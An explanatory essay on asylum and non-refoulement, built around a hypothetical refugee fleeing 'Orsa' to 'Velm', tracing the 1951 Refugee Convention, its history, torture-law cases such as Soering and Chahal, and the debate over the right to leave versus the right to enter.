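# Asylum, non-refoulement and the need for more than one sovereign

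## How asylum works and what it requires

Asylum is protection that a state grants on its territory to a person fleeing another state. Greek cities practised a form of it at their temples, and since 1951 its common legal basis has been a treaty, the Convention relating to the Status of Refugees. *Convention and Protocol relating to the Status of Refugees* (2015) summarises the treaty's definition of a refugee as someone who cannot or will not return to their country of origin because of a well-founded fear of persecution for their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Refugee status gets its value from the rule of non-refoulement (from the French for driving back), which forbids a state to send a person to a place where they face persecution or comparable serious harm.

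Most legal protection comes from a person's own state, through its police and courts. Asylum is for people whose own state endangers them, and it works by putting them under a different government. It therefore depends on sovereignty, which is final authority over a territory, including the power to decide who enters and whom to hand over. The world now has plural sovereignty, meaning that there are several such authorities and none can command the others.

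### One journey

In a hypothetical country called Orsa, a woman named Ines prints an opposition newsletter. A police officer advises her to stop, and a month later a prosecutor opens a sedition file on her. If a creditor were threatening her, she could go to the police or move to another town. Neither would protect her from the government, because the police in the next town work for the same ministry and the judge who would hear her complaint owes his job to the government that wants her in prison.

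So she decides to leave Orsa, but she would need an exit permit from the ministry that is investigating her. She walks over the hills at night into the neighbouring country, Velm, where a border patrol stops her. The guards could push her back across the border within the hour, but they drive her to a reception centre, where she explains what she fears and asks for asylum.

Velm, rather than a world court, now has to decide whether she is a refugee. The decision belongs to the state in which a person applies, as the United Nations refugee agency's handbook explains (UNHCR, 1992). An official interviews her and reads the newsletters. If he finds that she is a refugee, the law treats his decision as only recognising that she has been one since she first met the definition, so non-refoulement already protects her while he decides.

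In the fourth month, Orsa's embassy requests her extradition, the formal surrender of a person by one state to another for trial or punishment. The charge has changed from sedition to tax fraud. When Velm hesitates, Orsa threatens to charge it more for gas. Two strangers start asking about her in the town where she lives. Velm's court refuses the request, its government pays more for gas, and its police move her to another city.

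A year later she receives refugee status, a residence permit, the right to work and a travel document to replace the Orsan passport she cannot renew. She rents a shop and goes back to printing.

### The five conditions of refuge

Refuge here means safety from a persecutor, gained by getting beyond the persecutor's effective power. Ines found refuge because five conditions were met.

1. Exit. She could get out of Orsa. A person who cannot leave stays within reach of her pursuers, whatever other countries would have offered her.
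2. Entry. Velm let her in. A person whom every state turns away is stranded at a frontier, or back where she started.
3. An independent host. The officials who decided her case took no orders from Orsa. If they had, she would have changed her address and kept her persecutor.
4. A host able to resist pressure and pursuit. A host that lacks this strength gives her up to a threat or a bribe, or fails to stop the men at her door.
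5. Lawful status. Without it she is out of Orsa's hands and at the mercy of Velm's police, who can jail or expel her whenever they like.

A host can be independent and still be unable to resist a stronger state. Price's *Recovering Asylum's Political Roots* (2010), a history of asylum, describes the case of Pacytes, who led a failed revolt against the Persian king Cyrus and fled to the Greek city of Cyme. The Cymeans feared the gods if they surrendered a suppliant and feared war with Persia if they kept him, so they sent him to Mytilene. When Mytilene agreed to hand him over for a ransom, the Cymeans felt responsible and shipped him to Chios. The Chians dragged him from the shrine of Athena and gave him to the Persians in exchange for territory. Each city made its own decision, but having several possible hosts did not protect Pacytes, because all of them were weaker than Persia or wanted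 something Persia could offer.

The experience of refugees in the 1930s suggests that lawful status belongs with the other four requirements, because people without it could be expelled or imprisoned. *The Legal Status of Political Refugees, 1920–1938* (1938) records that Belgium and Holland secretly pushed large numbers of German Jews into each other's territory before they agreed to stop, and that France spent three million francs a year on imprisoning refugees who had no legal place to go. Status can also remain partial for decades. UNHCR's *Global Trends*, published in June 2026, describes William, who fled Angola for Zambia at the age of seven. He is now 60 and has a family and a business in Zambia, but his former refugee status still restricts his movements.

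### Ways of being sent back, and ways of being let in

Orsa could have recovered Ines without an extradition request. Extradition starts with a request from a foreign government, but a host state can deport a foreigner because it wants them gone, and it can turn someone away at the border with almost no procedure. All three would have put Ines in the same cell, so whether non-refoulement applies depends on where the person will end up and what awaits them there.

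Asylum also differs from resettlement, though newspapers often confuse the two. A person who claims asylum has already reached the host's territory, so the host must deal with her. In resettlement, a government selects refugees in another country, usually a poorer one near the war, and arranges their journey. The government sets the number and can set it close to zero. UNHCR estimated that 2.9 million refugees needed resettlement in 2025, and 81,800 people arrived by that route or through private sponsorship, about one for every 35 in need. The figure had been 188,800 the year before, and much of the drop followed from an order of 20 January 2025 that suspended the entry of most refugees through the United States' programme. Resettlement saves the people it reaches, but someone like Ines cannot claim it when she crosses the hills.

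### From the temple to the treaty

For most of its history, asylum was a matter between rulers. A fugitive at a Greek temple had to argue that his pursuers were abusing their authority over him, since touching the altar was not enough. If the city accepted his argument, it protected him, and his pursuers then had a quarrel with the city. A grant of asylum was a public judgment on another ruler and could start a war. Price notes that real leaders, unlike the kings in Greek tragedy, more often avoided the risk by turning the fugitive away.

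Some early forms of refuge needed only one sovereign. In imperial Rome, a slave could flee a cruel master to a statue of the emperor. A magistrate then had to hear the slave's complaint and, if he found it true, could order the slave sold to a new owner. The protection worked because the emperor outranked the master, so it offered nothing to a person whose persecutor was the emperor. Medieval churches also sheltered fugitives, under an authority that kings did not fully control. Kings steadily cut back this privilege, and in England Parliament abolished it in 1625.

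In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius set out a theory of asylum based on the territory of a foreign ruler. Four years earlier he had himself escaped from prison in a trunk of books and found asylum in France. Grotius held that states must extradite or punish fugitives who reach them, except those who suffer "undeserved enmity". His English contemporary Edward Coke went further and described divided kingdoms as "sanctuaries for servants or subjects flying to safety". Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that despots liked extradition treaties with one another because they "wish that no door should be opened to their subjects".

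Asylum can also protect murderers, and its defenders knew this. Jefferson called the sheltering of criminals an evil, though a lesser one than handing people to unjust courts. The Italian penal reformer Cesare Beccaria thought few things would prevent crime better than a general belief that real crimes would be punished everywhere. He still would not recommend extradition treaties until governments had milder laws and had given up arbitrary power. Emerich de Vattel, a Swiss jurist of the same century, argued that states should be generous to exiles but surrender poisoners, assassins and arsonists, whose crimes threaten every nation. His distinction still requires the host to judge whether the accusation is honest and the trial will be fair, and Orsa's tax charge against Ines shows how much can depend on that judgment. In 1833 Belgium became the first state to forbid by law the extradition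 of political offenders. Most of Europe, including the autocracies, copied the text because liberal states would otherwise not extradite ordinary criminals to them.

Until the 1880s, the people who needed asylum were mainly those whose rulers demanded them back. Others could simply move, and several liberal states on the Continent even let foreigners they were expelling choose the border. In the 1880s Germany began returning expelled foreigners to the border they had come from, and its neighbours responded with treaties that sent them back to their countries of origin. Expulsion, like extradition, could now return people to the rulers they had fled. Britain's Aliens Act of 1905, which restricted immigration, exempted people fleeing religious or political persecution, but the American quotas of 1921 and 1924 did not. Price concludes that asylum changed from a defence against extradition into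 a defence against deportation, but was still meant for the persecuted. He is arguing against scholars who regard the persecution test as a Cold War invention, and his evidence from jurists and statutes that the test is older is hard to dispute.

After the First World War, many people had no state. On 15 December 1921 the Soviet government stripped most Russian exiles of their citizenship, some 700,000 to 800,000 people by HistoryNet's count. They needed papers to cross borders but had no government to issue them. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, had just appointed the Norwegian explorer Fridtjof Nansen as its High Commissioner for Refugees. In 1922 he persuaded governments to issue an identity certificate that became known as the Nansen passport. According to *The Nansen passport* (Gatrell, 2017), about 450,000 refugees used one and 52 countries recognised it.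 It was normally valid for up to a year and gave its holder no right to a home or a job.

At first, the certificate also did not guarantee return to the country that had issued it. The League of Nations' *Arrangement of 12 May 1926 relating to the Issue of Identity Certificates* (1926) approved return visas in principle but left governments free to make exceptions. It also defined a Russian refugee as a person of Russian origin who lacked the protection of the Soviet government and had acquired no other nationality. The definition did not require persecution, because governments were trying to address the lack of any state's protection.

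States first accepted a binding rule against refoulement in the League of Nations' *Convention of 28 October, 1933 relating to the International Status of Refugees* (1933). They promised not to expel or turn back refugees they had authorised to live in the country, unless national security or public order required it. They also promised never to refuse entry to refugees at the frontier of their country of origin, where Ines met the patrol. Jaeger (2001), in *On the history of the international protection of refugees*, calls the convention a milestone but notes that Britain did not accept the promise about the frontier. Egypt reserved the right to expel refugees at any moment for public security. The treaty covered only Russians, Armenians and a few groups assimilated to them, so Ines's nationality alone would have ruled out protection under it. Its appendix lists just eight states that ratified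 or joined it.

A separate convention of February 1938 covered Jews and dissidents leaving Germany. It gave them weaker protection and even allowed host states, in extreme cases, to send them back to the Reich. The governments that met at Évian that July offered them few places. After the war, the United Nations set out to replace the separate agreements, and on 28 July 1951 a conference in Geneva adopted the present convention, which has one general definition of a refugee instead of lists of nationalities.

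### The people concerned today

UNHCR estimates that 117.8 million people, or one in every 70 on earth, remained displaced by persecution, conflict and violence at the end of 2025.

| Group | People, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Displaced inside their own country | 68.7 million |
| Refugees | 41.6 million |
| Asylum-seekers awaiting a decision | almost 9 million |

The rows add up to slightly more than the total because many Palestine refugees in Gaza are also displaced within Gaza, and the total includes them only once. The refugee figure combines 35.6 million people under UNHCR's mandate with 6 million Palestinians under a separate UN agency. Some of the people under UNHCR's mandate need protection but don't have formal refugee status.

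The total had been 123.2 million a year earlier, and this was its first fall in a decade. Some 1.9 million Afghan refugees went back in 2025, mostly from Iran and Pakistan after those governments changed their policies. UNHCR reports that most of the Afghan returns were involuntary, so the fall is not evidence that asylum succeeded. Of the refugees who remain abroad under UNHCR's mandate, 65 per cent live in a country next to their own.

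The largest group, 58 per cent of the total, never crossed a border. Many could not, and remain within reach of whoever drove them out. But some fled a militia or a front line, and their own government may be willing and able to shelter them in another province. Like the Roman slave, they can find refuge under a single sovereign, because the sovereign is not pursuing them. Ines had no such province. Her case is harder, and it raises the central question of which of the five conditions of refuge need several sovereigns and which could be met under one.

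## What the 1951 Refugee Convention obliges states to do

Ines came under the 1951 Convention when she crossed the hills from Orsa into Velm. Article 1A(2) defines a refugee as a person outside the country of their nationality. While she was still in Orsa, no foreign state owed her anything under the treaty, even though the same prosecutor was already after her and she had the same fear.

### Who is a refugee

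Ines must also have a well-founded fear, so the official who interviews her compares her account with what he can find out about Orsa. She does not have to prove that prison is likely. In *The scope and content of the principle of non-refoulement*, Lauterpacht and Bethlehem (2003) describe the test as a "real risk", which is more than conjecture but need not amount to a probability. UNHCR commissioned this opinion from the two international lawyers, who argue throughout for a generous reading of the treaty.

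To qualify as a refugee, a person must fear persecution, a term the treaty does not define. Officials and judges have to decide which harms are grave enough, so the threshold can vary with the country where the person seeks asylum.

The persecution must also be for one of the five reasons in the definition, and Ines qualifies because of her political opinion. A farmer who flees a famine, or a civil war that threatens everyone in his valley equally, may be in more danger than she is and still fall outside the definition. African states closed part of this gap in 1969 with a regional treaty that also covers people who flee their country because of invasion, occupation or serious public disorder.

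Lastly, Ines must be unable or, because of her fear, unwilling to use her own country's protection. If she had a second nationality, she would normally have to show the same about that country. Her refugee status lasts only as long as she lacks a government that will protect her. It can end if Orsa's regime falls and the reasons for her fear disappear, or if she becomes a citizen of Velm.

The original text was also limited to people who had become refugees because of events before 1 January 1951, and each state could choose whether to count events everywhere or only those in Europe. Governments were taking on duties towards people whom the war and its aftermath had already uprooted, so the text would not have covered Ines, whose newsletter came decades later. The 1967 Protocol, a separate treaty, removed the date limit. Its parties promise to apply Articles 2 to 34 of the Convention as if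 the words about 1951 were not there. States that had already limited their duties to events in Europe could keep that limit, and a very few did. UNHCR currently counts 149 states that have joined the Convention, the Protocol or both (Donmez, 2026).

### Crossing the border without permission

Ines broke Velm's immigration law when she walked in at night. Article 31 forbids Velm to punish her for it if she came directly from the place where she was in danger, reports to the authorities without delay, and shows good cause for entering illegally. UNHCR's introduction to the *Convention and Protocol relating to the Status of Refugees* explains that the rule exists because seeking asylum can require people to break immigration law. The introduction counts arbitrary detention purely for seeking asylum among the forbidden penalties.

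Ines meets the conditions fairly easily. The patrol found her before she could reach an office, but she asked for asylum at the first opportunity. If she had spent a few months in another country on the way, Velm could have argued that she did not come directly. Velm may restrict her movements while it sorts out her status, but only as far as necessary.

### The ban on return

Article 33(1) sets out non-refoulement in a single sentence. Article 42 lets states opt out of many of the Convention's articles when they join, but not this one. Lauterpacht and Bethlehem go through the sentence phrase by phrase, and several of the phrases have caused long disputes.

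The ban on refoulement binds every "Contracting State". That includes its provinces, its police and any private body that exercises public powers for it, such as an airline whose staff turn passengers away under a statute. Lauterpacht and Bethlehem hold that the ban also binds officials who act outside their country's territory. Governments that intercept boats at sea have disputed this.

Under Article 33, a state may not "expel or return" a refugee "in any manner whatsoever". Some delegates at the drafting said the article would leave extradition untouched. Lauterpacht and Bethlehem answer that the words allow no such exemption, and that an exemption would let a state defeat the ban by requesting extradition. Orsa would then have got Ines back through an extradition request.

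The argument about people at the border is harder, because forbidding Velm to turn refugees away there seems to create a right to asylum, which the Convention does not grant. Lauterpacht and Bethlehem agree that there is no such right. In their view, Velm may refuse Ines asylum but must then do something with her that does not put her in danger, such as giving her temporary protection or sending her to a safe third country. They point out that "refoulement" in French and Belgian law commonly includes refusal at the frontier. For Ines, their position is close to a right to enter, because if no third country will take her, Velm has to let her stay for as long as the danger lasts.

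Article 33 protects "a refugee", which includes Ines while she waits for Velm's decision. Article 31 supports this reading because it protects refugees from penalties for illegal entry, and people who have just entered illegally will almost never have papers recognising them as refugees. Lauterpacht and Bethlehem think it inconceivable that the treaty would protect such people from a fine but let states return them. They also reject the claim that the ban on return lapses when refugees arrive in very large numbers.

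Velm may not send her to "the frontiers of territories" where she would be at risk. The plural covers any dangerous place as well as Orsa, and Lauterpacht and Bethlehem extend it to a country that would send her on to Orsa. They also infer from the drafters' choice of "territories" rather than "states" that the ban can protect someone still inside her own country, for example in a foreign embassy. That is hard to reconcile with Article 1A(2), under which a person who has not left her country is not yet a refugee, and lawyers still disagree about it.

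The risk must be a threat to her "life or freedom". Lauterpacht and Bethlehem treat this as the same test as fear of persecution, relying on Paul Weis, a former head of UNHCR's legal division, who found that the drafters had used the two expressions interchangeably. If the test were stricter, as the wording suggests, Velm could recognise Ines as a refugee and then lawfully send her back. They also argue that the article now covers people who flee general violence, partly because the UN General Assembly has extended UNHCR's mandate to them. This argument is less secure. The Assembly can decide whom its agency helps, but a state's treaty duties come from what the state agreed to, and Article 33(1) repeats the five causes from the definition.

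### Refugees whom a state may send back

Article 33(2) denies this protection to a refugee whom the host state has reasonable grounds to regard as a danger to its security, and to one who has a final conviction for a particularly serious crime and is a danger to the community. The British delegate in 1951 thought it inevitable that, among so many refugees, some would be tempted to work for a foreign power against the country that had taken them in.

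A refugee who loses protection against return is still a refugee while she remains in the country, and she does not lose all her other rights under the Convention. *Commentary on the Refugee Convention 1951* (Grahl-Madsen, 1997) records that the conference rejected proposals to let states strip dangerous refugees of all their rights under the treaty.

Lauterpacht and Bethlehem interpret the exception narrowly. The danger must lie in the future and be very serious, and the state needs evidence about the individual refugee. It must weigh the danger she poses against the danger she would face if returned, and sending her away must remove or greatly reduce the threat. They also insist that the danger be to the host country, so a threat to some other state would not allow Velm to return Ines.

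But a persecuting state can make a refugee a danger to her host by threatening the host over what she does. Lauterpacht and Bethlehem quote Grahl-Madsen's list of threats to national security, which includes espionage, sabotage and activity against a foreign government that leads that government to threaten the host with serious repercussions. Ines prints a newsletter against Orsa, and Orsa has raised the price Velm pays for gas. The price rise is probably not serious enough, but if Orsa massed troops on the border, Velm's government could argue that her newsletter had become a danger to its security. Orsa's threat would then have given Velm the legal ground for returning her. The fourth condition of refuge, a host able to resist pressure, therefore matters even when the host obeys the treaty.

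Article 1F excludes some people from the Convention. It applies where there are "serious reasons for considering" that someone has committed a war crime, a crime against humanity or a crime against peace, has acted against the purposes of the United Nations, or committed a serious non-political crime abroad before the host country admitted them as a refugee. A conviction is not required. Orsa's accusation of tax fraud is meant to trigger the exclusion for serious non-political crimes. Orsa first alleged sedition, then changed the charge when it needed a foreign court to accept it. Velm's official has to decide whether to believe the new charge and whether the fraud would be serious enough for the exclusion to apply.

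### The absolute ban on return to torture

The law on torture has no exceptions of this kind. Article 3 of the Convention against Torture, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1984, forbids states from expelling, returning or extraditing anyone to a state where there are substantial grounds for believing they would be in danger of torture. This applies whether or not the person is a refugee, and whatever the torturer's reasons.

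The European Convention on Human Rights has its own Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment but does not mention sending people abroad. The European Court of Human Rights (1989) applied it to extradition in the case of Jens Soering, a German whom Britain had decided to hand over to the United States, where he was charged with murder. The European Database of Asylum Law's *Soering v. The United Kingdom* reports that extradition would breach Article 3 because he might be sentenced to death and because of the treatment he would face on death row in Virginia. The Refugee Convention would not have helped Soering, because he was not fleeing persecution and the country that wanted him was a democracy with an ordinary murder charge.

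Seven years later the Court decided the case of Karamjit Singh Chahal, an Indian citizen whom the British government considered dangerous. De Schutter's *The absolute prohibition of ill-treatment in deportation cases* reproduces the Court's account of his life. Chahal entered Britain illegally in 1971 to find work, and an amnesty gave him the right to stay in 1974. When he went back to India in early 1984, Punjab police arrested him. He became a prominent supporter of Sikh separatism, and Britain later tried to deport him to India as a suspected terrorist. He said he would be tortured there.

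Suppose Britain were bound only by the Refugee Convention. Chahal was outside India, so he would be a refugee if he had a well-founded fear of persecution there because of his politics or religion. Article 1F would exclude him only if there were serious reasons to think he had committed one of the acts it lists. Article 33(2), the exception to the ban on returning refugees, would not require a criminal conviction, only reasonable grounds for regarding him as a danger to British security. On Lauterpacht and Bethlehem's reading, evidence that he threatened only India would not be enough. But if Britain had good evidence that he posed a grave danger to Britain, the wording of Article 33(2) would let it send him to India, however serious the danger he faced there. Lauterpacht and Bethlehem disagree, but their argument depends on reading the later ban on torture into the 1951 text.

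In *Case of Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found that removing Chahal to India would violate Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The only question under the Convention was whether he faced a real risk of torture or other ill-treatment there. The judges acknowledged that states have immense difficulty in protecting their people from terrorist violence, but said that the ban on such treatment applied "irrespective of the victim's conduct". That includes conduct suspected of being terrorist, as the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Article 3* explains. A state cannot suspend the ban even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

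| | Refugee Convention, Article 33 | Convention against Torture, Article 3 | European Convention, Article 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm feared | Threat to life or freedom | Torture | Torture, or inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment |
| Cause of the harm | One of five | Any | Any |
| Exception for dangerous people | Yes | No | No |

One objection to an absolute ban is that it makes the host's population bear a risk for the sake of one dangerous man. The host may still prosecute him or send him to a country where he would be safe. But evidence that is good enough for an intelligence service may not be good enough for a criminal court, and other countries may refuse to take him. The host then cannot remove someone it fears, and the Court accepted that consequence.

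### A safe place at home

A claim for refugee status can also fail because part of the home country is safe. Lawyers call this the internal protection or internal flight alternative. The Convention's definition of a refugee does not mention it, but one argument for it is that the definition requires a refugee to lack her country's protection, and a person whose government would protect her in another province does not lack it.

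*The Michigan Guidelines on the Internal Protection Alternative* (Hathaway, 1999) warned that many countries were increasingly refusing people because they were at risk in only part of their own country, and that practice differed between states. UNHCR's *Guidelines on International Protection* (2003) tried to set limits. Under them, nobody has to try every refuge at home before seeking asylum abroad. The official must name a particular area and give the applicant a chance to respond. He must then establish that she could reach it safely and legally, that her persecutor would not follow her, and that she would face no new danger there. It must also be reasonable to expect her to live there, which rules out destitution but not a somewhat lower standard of living.

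Someone who fears a criminal gang may be able to live safely elsewhere in the country, because the gang may have no reach beyond one city and the police elsewhere may be honest. If the persecutor is the state, UNHCR presumes that there is no such internal alternative, because national authorities act throughout the country. It normally presumes the same if the persecutor is a local authority, because local authorities usually get their power from the state. The presumption can be overturned if the state controls only part of its territory or if the persecutor clearly has no power outside its own region. Neither is true of Orsa, so Ines's claim would not fail on this ground.

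UNHCR does not count a clan or militia with temporary control of an area as a source of protection, because protection has to come from a stable authority in full control of the territory and its people. Nor does it generally accept an international organisation that runs an area for a transitional period, since such an organisation lacks the attributes of a state.

### What the treaty leaves out

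The Convention obliges Velm not to send Ines back and to give her a series of rights once she is there lawfully, but it gives her no right to settle. Lauterpacht and Bethlehem state that neither the Convention nor international law in general contains a right to asylum. Under Article 34, states are to make naturalisation easier "as far as possible", and each government decides how far that is. The 1951 conference unanimously recommended that governments continue to receive refugees, but the recommendation is not binding because it is in the Final Act, the record of the conference, rather than in the treaty.

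The Convention also has no rule for dividing refugees among states. Its preamble states that asylum may place "unduly heavy burdens" on certain countries and that the problem needs international cooperation, but no article sets a quota or a payment. Velm must deal with Ines because she walked into Velm. If 500,000 Orsans followed her, Velm would owe each of them the same duty, and the countries beyond Velm would owe them nothing until they arrived there. That gives every government a reason to keep refugees from reaching its border.

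The treaty also gives Ines no access to an international court. Under Article 38, states can take a dispute about the Convention to the International Court of Justice, but a refugee cannot. UNHCR supervises the treaty, and states promise to cooperate with it and send it information, but UNHCR cannot overrule them. Ines has to rely on the courts of Velm, to which Article 16 gives her free access. If those judges take orders from a government that wants to please Orsa, nobody above them can correct the decision. Soering was better placed because he could file an application against Britain at Strasbourg himself.

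A government that finds all this too onerous can leave. Article 44 lets a state withdraw from the Convention with a year's notice.

### States that have not joined

The two refugee treaties have 149 parties, and more than forty members of the United Nations have joined neither. One of these is Pakistan, from which many of the Afghans counted in 2025 returned. Whether non-refoulement binds such states depends on customary international law, which can bind a state that has signed no treaty. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law.

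Lauterpacht and Bethlehem argue that non-refoulement has become a rule of customary law. Its wording is general enough to serve as law for all states, a wide and representative range of states supports it, and in their view state practice is consistent. In 2001 they counted 169 states that had accepted some form of non-refoulement in the Refugee Convention, the Convention against Torture or the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. That December, the parties to the refugee treaties declared that it was part of customary law. UNHCR's governing committee had gone further in 1982, when it described the principle as progressively becoming a peremptory rule, meaning one that states cannot set aside by agreement.

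This evidence has weaknesses. The treaties already bound the states that made the 2001 declaration, so it reveals little about what other states accept. State practice is also less consistent than a customary rule requires. Lauterpacht and Bethlehem themselves hesitate to rely on national laws, because these differ so much over exceptions. Donmez reports that in July 2026 UNHCR's Elizabeth Tan was still expressing concern about pushbacks and forced returns. Defenders of the rule can reply that a government that denies a pushback, or pleads an emergency, is not claiming a right to return refugees to their persecutors. But that reply doesn't cover governments that return refugees without offering any such denial or excuse.

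The argument that non-refoulement is customary law is strongest where the danger is torture, since the ban on torture is widely accepted as customary law and allows no exceptions. It is weaker for the full refugee rule, with its five causes of persecution and its security exception. In either case, as with the treaty, a person in Ines's position would still need a court in the host state willing to apply the rule.

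### Wording that needs several states

Three phrases in the Convention make sense only if there is more than one state. A refugee must be "outside the country" of her nationality. The duty falls on a "Contracting State", which has made its promise to other states. That state may not send her to "the frontiers of territories" where she would be in danger. If Orsa and Velm merged, Ines could be in the same shop, with the same prosecutor looking for her, and none of the three phrases would describe her situation.

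The drafters wrote for their own time, so their wording does not prove that protection must take this form. The Convention against Torture prohibits return to "another State" and would have the same difficulty after a merger. Article 3 of the European Convention would not, because it forbids torture without mentioning borders, and the merged state would still have to obey it. But Soering and Chahal won because Britain held them and a court could order Britain not to remove them. In the merged state, Ines would already be under the control of the government she feared, and the court would have to restrain that government directly.

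## The right to leave and the missing right to enter

Ines had to leave Orsa and enter Velm before Velm could protect her. The law on those two steps comes mostly from texts other than the Refugee Convention, and it gives her a right to leave Orsa but no matching right to enter Velm.

### The texts

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948. Article 13 gives everyone the right to move about and choose a home within a state's borders, to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their own. Under Article 14, "Everyone has the right to seek and to enjoy in other countries asylum ..." Nobody can invoke this right against a prosecution that genuinely arises from a non-political crime or from acts against the purposes of the United Nations. Orsa now claims to want Ines for tax fraud, so it matters whether her prosecution genuinely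 arises from that crime.

The Declaration is not a treaty. The right to leave became a treaty obligation through Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the Assembly adopted in 1966 and which came into force ten years later. Article 12 says, "Everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own." A state may restrict that freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. In *Towards a Symmetrical World*, the British philosopher Phillip Cole (2006) reports that a restriction must also be proportionate and the least intrusive measure that would work, and that guidelines called the Siracusa Principles help to interpret the Covenant's limits. Two writers he cites thought it highly unlikely that a poor country could stop its doctors and nurses from emigrating,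 even when its health system was close to collapse, because the government could protect its hospitals in less intrusive ways. Sealing off an outbreak of a highly infectious disease could pass the test.

Criminal proceedings are a more ordinary ground for keeping someone in the country. Governments can often find a respectable reason most easily for the people they most want to keep. For example, Orsa could bar Ines from leaving while the prosecutor investigates her for sedition, and a foreign observer might find that reasonable.

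The Covenant contains no right of asylum. When the UN Commission on Human Rights discussed a binding right soon after the Refugee Convention, a delegate objected that states would not "sign a blank cheque for the future", according to the UN record of the debate.

International law pairs the right to leave with one right of entry, the right to go home. *A Right to Leave but No Right to Enter Elsewhere* (Marques Pedro and Mindus, 2021) cites a 1963 UN report by José Inglés, which linked the two so that a person refused entry elsewhere would still have somewhere to go. That is reasonable protection for a student or a trader, but the only country that must admit Ines is the one where she faces prosecution.

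### How "be granted" became "enjoy"

The 1948 draft had promised more, giving everyone the right "to seek and be granted" asylum in other countries. The General Assembly's Third Committee, which deals with human rights, discussed it in Paris on the afternoon of 3 November. The United Nations' *Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), the minutes of that session, records that Baroody of Saudi Arabia proposed deleting "and be granted". He agreed that persecuted people should be able to enjoy asylum, but said that a right to obtain it in the country of one's choice would flagrantly violate that country's sovereignty. He added that the draft named no one to direct refugees to one country instead of another.

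Mrs Corbet, speaking for Britain, supported him and proposed the words "to enjoy". She said that Britain had sheltered Garibaldi, Mazzini, Kossuth, Marx and Lenin by choice, never under obligation, and intended to keep that choice. She took the right "to enjoy asylum" to mean that any state could shelter a refugee and refuse requests to extradite him. On her reading, Article 14 begins with "everyone" but mainly protects a freedom of governments. Ines may ask Velm for asylum without being punished for asking, and Velm may grant it and decline to surrender her to Orsa, but she has no complaint under Article 14 if Velm refuses.

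Corbet also feared that a duty to admit refugees would encourage persecution, because a government could harass an unwanted minority and then invite it to use its right of asylum abroad. This worry is serious, since a persecutor who wants people gone does benefit when other countries must take them. But the minority in her example is already in danger and would be no safer if the other countries could refuse them. As a compromise, the Dutch delegate, Beaufort, suggested keeping "be granted" and adding "to the extent that this is possible", because his country had admitted thousands of German Jews in 1938 and found that it could not take them all.

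The next morning, the committee voted 18 to 14, with 8 abstentions, to delete "and be granted", according to the United Nations' *Hundred and Twenty-Second Meeting* (1948). It then adopted the British text by 30 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Only Bolivia voted against, because it preferred the stronger draft. Support for leaving entry to each state was weaker than the second vote suggests, since the delegates of Uruguay, the Netherlands and Pakistan explained that they had opposed the deletion and accepted "to enjoy" as better than the text it left.

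France objected, in a note beside its proposal in the United Nations list of amendments, that there was no point in proclaiming a right without saying who had the duty to give effect to it. René Cassin, the French delegate, argued that the other rights in the Declaration were claims on the society in which a person lived, whereas asylum was international by nature. He wanted the United Nations to be responsible for securing it, working with the countries concerned. A joint French and Brazilian version of this proposal lost by 24 votes to 12, with 9 abstentions.

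Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all voted against it. The Soviet delegate, Pavlov, had called a right to seek asylum worthless without a means of obtaining it, and he tried to restore the guarantee by adding "to receive" to the British text. But he rejected a role for the United Nations as interference in the domestic affairs of states. Shortly before the asylum debate, he had objected to the right to leave on the same ground, insisting that each state could regulate departures across its frontiers as it liked. Cassin voted for the final article because he thought the Declaration needed something on asylum, but he still called it a mistake to recognise a right to seek asylum without obliging states to grant it or calling on the United Nations for support.

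### The attempts of 1967 and 1977

The General Assembly returned to the subject on 14 December 1967, when it unanimously adopted a declaration on asylum, as *The United Nations Declaration on Territorial Asylum* (2016) records. The United Nations' *Declaration on Territorial Asylum* (1967) says that states should not reject at the frontier a person entitled to asylum. This went further than the 1948 wording and would have covered Ines when the patrol stopped her. But the declaration allows exceptions for national security and mass arrivals, and it lets the host state judge whether there are grounds for asylum. It is also a General Assembly resolution, which does not bind states as a treaty would.

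The 1967 Declaration on Territorial Asylum was clearer about relations between governments. United Nations (1979) quotes its description of asylum as "a peaceful and humanitarian act", which no other state may regard as unfriendly. On these terms, Orsa has no legitimate grievance against Velm for sheltering Ines. Corbet wanted to protect this freedom to grant asylum. If a host is struggling with the number of refugees, the declaration says only that other states shall "consider" measures to lighten the burden.

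A treaty was supposed to follow. According to a United Nations report to the Assembly, experts met in Geneva from 28 April to 9 May 1975 to review a draft. That December the Assembly asked for a conference to consider and adopt a convention on territorial asylum, according to the United Nations' *Rapport de la Conférence* (1977). The conference was scheduled for 10 January to 4 February 1977. On the afternoon of 2 February, delegates were still discussing Article 3, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 25th Meeting* (1977). The conference ended without adopting a convention.

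*Australia and the Abortive Convention on Territorial Asylum*, a history of the negotiations, describes how UNHCR and some international lawyers hoped to go beyond Article 14 and the 1967 text, and how governments, Australia's significantly among them, thwarted them. This failure is better evidence of what states would accept than the unanimous vote ten years earlier, because states could later disregard the 1967 text.

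### A key that opens only one side of the door

Cole thinks that a universal right to leave is incoherent without a universal right to enter. Emigrating means crossing a border, he argues, so a right to emigrate must be a right to cross one, "or else it is no right at all". Both the state a person is leaving and the state she is approaching can stop her at the border, so if she has a right to cross it, neither may stop her.

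In *Free movement and the asymmetry between exit and entry* (2006), the political theorist Rainer Bauböck illustrates the problem by describing a building. You live in a room with several double doors to the rooms around it, and each room has a guard. Your guard must give you, whenever you ask, a key that unlocks every door out of your room. But if the inner doors to all the other rooms are locked and your key does not fit them, you are still a prisoner. Bauböck concludes that freedom to emigrate requires "at least one other open room".

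That is much less than Cole wants, and several objections explain the difference. The legal philosopher John Finnis, whom Marques Pedro and Mindus quote, observes that the duty to let a person out clearly falls on the state she is in, but it is far from clear that every other community has a duty to let her in. Cole answers that a migrant seeks entry at one particular border, so the duty falls on the state behind it. A second objection is that letting people out only requires a state to do nothing, while letting them in requires it to act. Cole replies that this assumes borders are normally closed. If they are normally open, the state acts when it closes one.

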